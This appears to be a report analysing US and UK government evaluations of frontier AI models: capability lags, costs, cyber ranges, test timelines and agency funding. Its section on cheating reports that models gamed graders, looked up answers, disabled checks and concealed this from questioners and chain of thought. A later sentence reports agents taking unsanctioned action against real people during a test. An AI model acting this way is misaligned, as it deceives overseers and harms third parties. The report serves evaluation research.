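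### From points to months

To turn ratings into a lag, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line through the frontier models, which are those that beat every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar in ability to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

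The statistical error in this figure is small. If GPT-5 also rated about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 58 points a month. At that rate, DeepSeek's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress. The larger uncertainties come from the assumptions behind the scale.

A single rating assumes that one main ability explains most of the results, which is roughly true. UK AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But DeepSeek V4 Pro outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the mathematics contests, 97% to 92%, and trailed it on PortBench, 44% to 60%. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a six-month-old model overall and to a four-month-old one in hacking. The overall lag can therefore overstate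 or understate the lag in any one skill.

The comparison also assumes that CAISI elicited every model's abilities equally well. Z.ai supplied a prompt for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower, which is more than the gap between most of the models in the report. In its July capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the outer filters that block requests. UK AISI found that raising token limits changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A limit that holds back the newest models most would make the lag look shorter than it is.

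The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results, by CAISI's reading, put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. CAISI says it committed to its tests before seeing the results, which protects its eight-month estimate from cherry-picking but not from an unlucky choice of tests. CAISI was less careful in one chart in the May report, which compares DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell behind.

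The change of tests between reports also makes it hard to tell whether Chinese developers were catching up. CAISI's matches imply a lag of eight months for DeepSeek in the spring and six for GLM-5.2 in the summer. But the July rating left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and that omission may explain some of the two-month difference. CAISI could resolve this by rating both models on the same tests.

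### Other estimates of the lag

DeepSeek claimed less for V4 than CAISI's comparison suggests. Its technical paper put the model three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which calls this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. The developer's and government's estimates therefore differ by about two to five months, rather than six.

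Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has its own index of overall ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simpler method than CAISI's. The method matches a new open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the most similar results on hacking tests, then counts the months between their releases.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
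|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, overall | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, overall | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

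The most reassuring result is that CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, although they used different tasks. UK AISI got the same result whether it allowed 2.5 million or 50 million tokens per task. The two evaluations were not completely independent, since CAISI ran its agents in UK AISI's software, but a fault in either set of tasks would probably have made the results differ. The two units later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together and found that it too trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

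People have drawn opposite conclusions about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the May report as a claim that Chinese models were losing ground. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Both could be right. When the frontier speeds up, each month of progress adds more points, so a rival that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability. UK AISI warned against using its result to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

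### Cost comparisons

CAISI also compared what the models cost to use. It looked for an American model that did at least as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and cost no more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. CAISI compared the two models' costs on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

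UK AISI compared the cost of DeepSeek with that of Claude Opus 4.5, which DeepSeek had matched on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek at $0.28. This is compatible with CAISI's figures because CAISI checked whether a buyer could find an American model as cheap as DeepSeek, while UK AISI measured how much the same hacking ability had cost when it was new. Both agencies left out the cost of failed tasks, which matters to anyone who pays for every attempt.

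The lag might be shorter if the models were compared at equal cost. CAISI gave them all the same number of tokens, but at these prices an attacker with a fixed budget could afford far more attempts with DeepSeek.

### Models that cheat

An agent with tools can pass a test in ways the tester never intended. NIST published CAISI's findings on this in late 2025. CAISI defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it. The definition covers models that broke no stated rule, because the score is misleading even if nothing in the task indicated that the exploit was off limits.

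CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination", in which a model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. It built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for both, and found these shares of attempts that succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for answers to hacking puzzles | 0.3% |
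| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks so that tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

All of these figures are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. Most are too small to matter, but the last is not. Suppose a model scores 30% on CVE-Bench, with 4.8 points of that coming from cheating, so that its score without cheating is 25.2%. If the tasks are equally hard, the difference equals about 42 points on CAISI's scale, more than the margin of error on DeepSeek's rating. The effect on an overall rating would be much smaller, since CVE-Bench is only one of many tests used to estimate it.

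Cheating distorts a comparison most when some models do it more than others. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered benchmarks so that no honest solution existed, and found that more capable models generally cheated more, according to NIST's review of earlier work. This would exaggerate the lead of the strongest models and penalise those that followed the instructions as intended. When Scale AI blocked its agents' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, their scores fell by about 15%.

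By July 2026 UK AISI had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. CyberScoop reports that all five models tested, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, tried to cheat. Asking the models about it did not reliably reveal the cheating, and their chain of thought often contained no sign of it, so testers have to check what the agent actually did. CAISI recommends reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes in the tasks and telling the model plainly what it may not do. It also wants shared rules for each benchmark, such as whether agents may use the internet, so that different testers' scores are comparable.

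### Simulated company networks

UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. The institute defines success in advance, for example as control of a certain part of the network, and its staff can check whether the model achieved it. They don't need a statistical model to interpret the result.

"The Last Ones" is a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI divides an attack on it into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the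 model was still making progress as it approached that limit.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove an improvement over the earlier version's three in ten. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system, provided better evidence. No earlier model had completed it, and the new version did so in three of ten attempts.

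The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore built harder ranges, and spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses.

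OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in every completed run, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

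GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the result more convincing because they show that the range was too hard for a strong earlier model under the same conditions. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% on this network. A bigger limitation is that all the runs used the same network, and the models might do worse on another. The range can also no longer rank the best models by success rate, only by speed and cost.

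The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists from the technical report:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not apply to the public versions.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
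- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models better starting access than UK AISI had intended.

The setup mistake is the most awkward of these because it let the models skip a stage of the attack, so every successful run was on an easier range than the one UK AISI had designed. Zero Energy also differs from most real companies, which use cloud services and have real users and old equipment. Some of these differences would help an attacker and others would hinder one.

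UK AISI still concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. Larger budgets, a better scaffold or human guidance might produce stronger results. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

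## Release schedules and the time a careful test takes

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and leading developers now often release a new top model in half that time. NIST's older programmes run on slower schedules. A TREC year lasts about eight months, from registration in March to the conference in November. A developer can make one submission to FRTE every four months, though in 2017 NIST needed only about ten days to score a submission. NIST published the plan for its ARIA pilot in 2024 and the results in 2025. Such schedules work for face recognition, where a year-old algorithm can still be among the best.

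### Test times and release intervals

CAISI works much faster. On 30 September 2025 it published results for seven models on 19 benchmarks, including V3.1 and two other models from DeepSeek. One of the American models was GPT-5, which had come out in August, according to Digital Today, so CAISI tested it and published the results within two months of its release.

Later reports covered fewer benchmarks. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, the date on the report, but released it on 17 July. The quickest report was the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released the model.

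| Model | Tester | Model released | Results published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 24 + 12 = 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 14 + 17 = 31 |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |

Developers' own intervals in 2026 were longer than this, but not by much:

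| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 23 + 28 = 51 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 16 June | GLM-5.3, 14 August | 14 + 31 + 14 = 59 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 23 April | GPT-5.6, 9 July | 7 + 31 + 30 + 9 = 77 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | 15 + 31 + 30 + 23 = 99 |

The four intervals average about 72 days. At that pace, a developer would release three more models during one TREC year. The intervals are only a rough guide, since each is a single gap and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

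A published result describes a developer's newest model for only part of the time between releases. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 described the newest model for 28 of the 59 days between that model's release and GLM-5.3's, or 47% of the time. The Kimi K3 assessment did so for 92 of 99 days because it was published soon after the model's release.

### Where the days go

Some of the work can happen before a model arrives:

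| Stage | Before the model arrives | After it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Nearly everything | Repairs to faulty tasks |
| Access | Contracts, secure rooms, servers | Installing or connecting to the model, checking the setup |
| Elicitation | A standard scaffold | Finding prompts and settings that suit the model |
| Runs | Software that starts and scores them | Computing time, supervision of agents |
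| Checking transcripts | Tools that flag suspicious attempts | Reading what they flag |
| Review and clearance | Agreed rules on what to publish | Approval of the findings |

Evaluators' access to a model can limit which tests they run. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI intended to run its usual tests after the release.

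Elicitation is the hardest stage to prepare, because nobody knows in advance which setup will bring out a new model's best performance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that testers have to experiment with scaffolds and then read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a task by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

Runs are easier to speed up. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so 12 such runs would take about 21 days one after another but only about two days in parallel. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. The saving can be large because reaching the same standard error takes about five times as many attempts on tasks with a 50% success rate as on tasks with a 5% rate. The number needed is proportional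 to the variance, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the first case and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the second. The analysis has to account for the early stopping.

Automated runs still need people to watch them. During a routine hacking evaluation, UK AISI found that its agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Review took nine of the 31 days for GLM-5.2. The report is dated 8 July but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so staff were evidently still editing at the end. CAISI was quicker with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It left one benchmark out of the cost comparison because of technical problems with a run of GPT-5.4 mini, and updated the page a day after publishing it.

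### Access before release

An evaluator can gain time by starting before the public release. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

The release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 shows how short the later stages can be. OpenAI had itself spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The Trump administration then asked the company to stagger the release, and a limited preview began on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve customers one by one and that a wider release might follow a couple of weeks later.

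CAISI did further testing during this period, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission. CAISI may have had the model before the preview, so it may have had more than 13 days for testing before the public release.

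UK AISI had less certain access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. In October, the US administration dropped its request that developers withhold new models from the institute, according to The Straits Times.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, which are organisations chosen to get it early. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

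CAISI's record gives some idea of what each window would allow:

- In 14 days, CAISI could have completed only the narrow Kimi K3 assessment.
- In 30 days, it could also have completed the 22 days of work on GLM-5.2 and the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The GLM-5.2 report would have missed the deadline by a day, but officials can act on a result before it is public.
- In 90 days, it could have completed every test in the table, but UK AISI could not have built Zero Energy.

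The comparison is imperfect because CAISI tested these models after release, with no deadline that depended on the result. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. But the window ends when trusted partners get the model, which happens before the public does. If a preview like GPT-5.6's followed a full 30 days, the government would have 43 days before general release.

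The details of the final rules are unknown. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which partners would qualify.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding an outside assessor from a federally funded research centre. It describes the added time as manageable because these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Those resources would shorten the preparation, but the assessor would still need part of the 30-day window to examine each model.

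### When the tested model is not the released one

During training, developers save successive versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints. An early test may use a checkpoint that the developer then trains for several more weeks. Much of this later training is post-training, which comes after the model has learned from a huge body of text and teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks.

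Post-training can change a model enough to justify a new product. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. It overtook GPT-6 Astra on a widely used private index of model ability, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

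On CAISI's scale, the best American models gained nearly 58 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If one model improved at that rate for the last 30 days before release, its odds of solving a task would rise by a factor of 10^(58/400), or about 1.4. If it had solved a task half the time, it would now solve it 58% of the time. A quick recheck on 50 such tasks could easily miss this gain, because the difference between two independent sets of 50 attempts has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

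Developers may also change a system because of the test. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. If these included changes to the model or its filters, they may well have made it safer, but test results from before the changes no longer described it exactly.

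An evaluator can retest only the part of a system that has changed. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained safety filter, after a dispute over a technique for getting the model to do security work. According to Techopedia, CAISI confirmed that the new filter blocked this technique in more than 99% of attempts. A check like this is fast because it covers a single technique, but it doesn't show whether the filter stops others.

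For open-weight models, the tester chooses which version to test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at reduced precision because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. The result therefore applied to the model Z.ai's users were getting, but anyone who downloaded the full-precision weights would have a slightly different one.

### How long a test stays useful

In estimating what CAISI needs, IFP assumes that evaluation suites "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who build them for other work. NIST's face recognition tests did last that long. For example, a mugshot test from 2013 still measured progress in 2018.

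CAISI's suite changed much faster. Its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking used eight benchmarks. By 1 May, 140 days later, CAISI had dropped four of them from its main results: CVE-Bench, Cybench, and the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. All seven models in the December report had scored between 85% and 91% on MMLU-Pro, so the test did little to distinguish them. Cybench scores ranged from 17% to 74%, so that test was not yet too easy, but CAISI had occasionally caught models looking up Cybench answers on the web.

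Models were also close to the maximum score on some of the tests that were kept. GPT-5 scored 92% on OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of 30 contest problems, in the December report, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% in the May report. Hacking tests have also become outdated quickly. No model had completed one such test, The Last Ones, before April 2026. By late July, four publicly released closed models had done so, and Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten.

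An exhausted test can still be useful. The strongest models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, but Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, so the test still ranked open-weight models clearly. CAISI also keeps old results from six "historical" benchmarks in its statistical model to help place newer models on the same scale as older ones. IFP's assumption is therefore reasonable for tracking models some way behind the leaders, but it looks wrong for the leaders themselves. An agency that disbanded its test builders after the first suite would soon have few tests that could measure the leading models.

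### Whether governments can keep pace

The case that government evaluators can test carefully within release schedules rests largely on preparation. UK AISI's Inspect software is the clearest example. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a "solver" (such as a scaffold) that works on each item, and a scorer. Testers can run the same test on a new model by changing one setting, and can use each other's work. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used an existing Inspect version of the FrontierScience benchmark and rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect. Shared software probably also helped the two agencies produce a joint result on Kimi K3 in a week.

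The summer of 2026 was a hard test of this approach. In the 37 days from 16 June to 23 July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, checked Fable 5's new filter, tested GPT-5.6 and reported on Kimi K3 with UK AISI. Much of this work overlapped. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", though OpenAI had good reason to speak well of the government at the time.

The testers covered less because they worked quickly. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' ratings, and the assessment did not cover biology or general ability. The assessment also gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21% in the report CAISI had released six days earlier. The settings or the scoring had probably changed, which makes the two reports' results harder to combine.

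An agency's workload also grows with the number of developers. If five companies each release a flagship every 72 days, a new one arrives about every 14 days. At 22 days per assessment, the agency would have one or two in progress at all times, not counting Chinese models or retests. Releases also come in clusters. For example, Meta and SpaceXAI both updated their models in the week that GPT-5.6 came out.

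The dates support a limited version of the optimistic case. If tests and access are ready, a government can measure a new model on a known set of tasks in one to five weeks, soon enough to inform a release decision. Developers can allow more time for testing by delaying a launch, as OpenAI did for 13 days. But a delay that short helps only if suitable tests already exist, and UK AISI would have had to start building Zero Energy five months earlier.

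## Money, pay and procurement

An agency that builds tests before the models arrive has to pay its test builders between releases. NIST's older programmes were cheap because participants paid much of the cost, for example by running their own search systems in TREC. An agency that tests frontier models has to write difficult tasks, pay for long agent runs and recruit people whom AI developers also want to hire.

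### CAISSI's budget

The US Congress can authorize spending, which sets a limit, but an agency gets the money only when Congress appropriates it. President Trump signed the appropriation for fiscal 2026 on 23 January, almost four months after the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The congressional agreement provides at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISSI, then called CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

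CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Most accounts put CAISI's funding at $15 million a year, which is the appropriation plus half the loan. IFP notes that the loan was mainly meant to help federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's current mandate.

The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides into a base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office in June, gives the total as $28 million without explaining the difference.

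The House Science Committee backed less money, voting 29–0 in June for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the $20 million to a procedural rule that keeps such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this money would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, but slightly better.

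At the end of November, agencies still had no full-year appropriation for 2027. A stopgap law holds them at 2026 levels until 11 December. It passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds expects another stopgap, lasting until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). If Congress passes neither another stopgap nor a full budget, agencies face their third funding lapse of the year.

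At the 2026 rate, CAISSI gets at most about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it is left over, CAISSI's funding has fallen from $15 million a year to $10 million while its workload has grown.

### What the requested increase would buy

NIST's budget submission breaks down the $16 million increase:

| Item | $ million | Share |
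|---|---|---|
| Contracts for research, services and goods | 5.7 | 35% |
| Salaries and benefits | 5.1 | 32% |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 | 12% |
| Equipment | 1.8 | 11% |
| Grants | 0.8 | 5% |
| Maintenance, supplies, travel and other | 0.7 | 4% |

The salary budget would pay for 34 new posts, including five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyberattacks. NIST expects recruiting to take time, so it budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year.

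In return for the increase, NIST promises to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. The number would rise to 12 a year from 2029. If five companies each release a flagship model every 72 days, that makes about 25 a year, and eight reports would cover roughly a third of them. These figures exclude the tests CAISI runs without publishing the results.

The request would increase funding for only one NIST programme, artificial intelligence. Total funding for NIST's laboratories would fall by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Biotechnology would lose 35% of its base budget, and fundamental measurement research would lose about $53 million. CAISI can use NIST's expertise in both fields to test frontier AI, so the cuts may offset some of its budget increase by reducing the help it gets from colleagues.

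### The British comparison

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The funding ratio apparently uses the American figure of $15 million, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million. That budget is about eight times the $11 million base in NIST's request and almost nine times the $10 million appropriation. Anyone quoting such a ratio should therefore say whether the American figure includes the loan.

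The two ratios together imply that UK AISI has up to twice as much money per employee. It can spend the difference on computing, outside contractors or better pay.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its evaluation centre if it matched Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. This comparison reflects political priority more than need, because testing a given model costs about the same in either country.

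### The Institute for Progress cost model

IFP estimated what it would cost CAISI to carry out the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gave it. A "limited" version would cost $26 million a year. It could run the core tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but could do little with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" version would carry out all the tasks for $84 million.

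The model starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal grade (GS-15) in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration, a factor based on NIST's own accounts:

all-in cost per employee = $195,200 × 1.8 ≈ $351,000

IFP then estimates the staff needed for each of four kinds of work. In the equipped version, it budgets $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing the findings and shaping international standards, and $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government. The total of $52 million would pay for about 150 people at the all-in rate. IFP also adds one support employee for every six to ten technical employees, and a 10% buffer for other overhead. Contracts and grants add another 10% of the resulting base, and computing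 adds 8%.

Since the total is 1.18 times the base, the parts come out as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Limited | Equipped |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overhead (the base) | 22.0 | 71.2 |
| Contracts and grants | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Computing | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Total | 26.0 | 84.0 |

Two of IFP's assumptions deserve caution. It applies one salary to everybody, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. It also assumes that test builders will move on to other work once the first tests exist. Tests of frontier AI go out of date quickly, so test building, the most expensive part of the model, may cost more in later years than IFP allows.

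### Whether 8% is enough for computing

Going by UK AISI's published costs, the computing budget looks ample at first. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168, or about $2,000 altogether. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs cost about $4,700. Building the network took five months of work and must have cost far more.

A whole suite costs more. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on UK AISI's short hacking tests. Suppose an agency has 1,000 tasks at that price and lets each model try every task five times:

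1,000 × 5 × $12.50 = $62,500 per model

For 25 models a year, that comes to about $1.6 million. The equipped budget of $5.7 million easily covers this, but the limited budget of $1.8 million would have only about $200,000 left for everything else.

The margin disappears when the agency looks for a model's best performance. Trying ten scaffolds on the full suite would raise the yearly bill to about $16 million, though a sensible tester would first compare them on a small sample. Measuring rare failures is also expensive, and can cost about $600,000 for a failure rate of one in 1,000 on long tasks. The equipped budget would cover nine such measurements a year and the limited one about three, with little or nothing left for routine tests.

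IFP's 8% is therefore plausible for running a standard set of tests once on each new model, but too low for an agency that wants to find the limits of what a model can do. NIST's request has no separate line for computing. Equipment and the line for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges make up 23% of the increase, and contracts may also cover cloud services. NIST may therefore be planning to spend a larger share on computing than IFP's 8%.

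### Pay and hiring rules

Most of the technical posts in NIST's request carry a salary of $143,913, and the senior ones $169,279, both well below the $195,200 in IFP's model. IFP argues that to compete with industry, CAISI needs to pay its scientists and engineers at the GS-15 grade or above, and its senior researchers more than that grade's maximum. NIST can already pay above that maximum in some cases through special categories for senior scientists. But according to *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026), Trump has formalized a plan to freeze most federal salaries at 2026 levels in January, and NIST had already assumed no raise in its request.

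The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the unit stronger hiring powers. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary hire technical experts outside the normal appointment rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary, far above the ordinary maximum. The Secretary could hire only 15 people this way, about a tenth of the technical staff in IFP's equipped version. According to the House Science Committee, Obernolte offered an amendment to allow as many as the work required, but withdrew this one too. Colleagues who do similar work for $143,913 could also resent a small group on special pay.

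Money is only one obstacle to hiring. CAISI employs only US citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who work on AI in the United States, and staff must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Classified tests require a security clearance. Federal conflict-of-interest law (18 U.S.C. § 208) generally bars employees from official matters that affect their own finances, so a recruit with shares in a developer normally has to sell them or stay out of work that affects the company. Staying out is a problem in a small unit, because the expert who knows a company's models best can't help test them. That expert may also have to avoid tests of the company's competitors, since a rival's bad result could raise the value of the shares.

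NIST's careers page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six CAISI teams as "not hiring at this time", though one still takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies. The page gives no reason for the halt. Budget uncertainty is a likely explanation, since the new fiscal year began on 1 October with stopgap funding. A lack of work is unlikely to be the reason, because NIST had asked for 34 more posts.

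### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) say instead that the department selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

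The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head while Commerce looked for a permanent one.

CAISI assessed several major models that summer despite this turnover. The turnover probably did more damage to work that takes longer than one director's tenure, such as recruiting a team or planning the next generation of tests.

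The Burns case also shows a dilemma for any public tester of frontier models. Very few organisations can afford to train such models, so most people who have done so have worked for a company the agency must test. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment at OpenAI. Former employees know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be and can recognise a poor test setup. They may also favour an old employer or hold a grudge against it, and rivals can question their results even if they do neither. An outsider such as Fall avoids most of that suspicion but has to rely on staff for technical judgment.

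Rules on shareholding and recusal deal with financial conflicts of interest, but they can't remove friendships or the hope of a future job at a developer. An agency can reduce the remaining risk by having people with different backgrounds check each result and by publishing its methods, so that a biased test is easier to spot.

### Buying computing, model access and expertise

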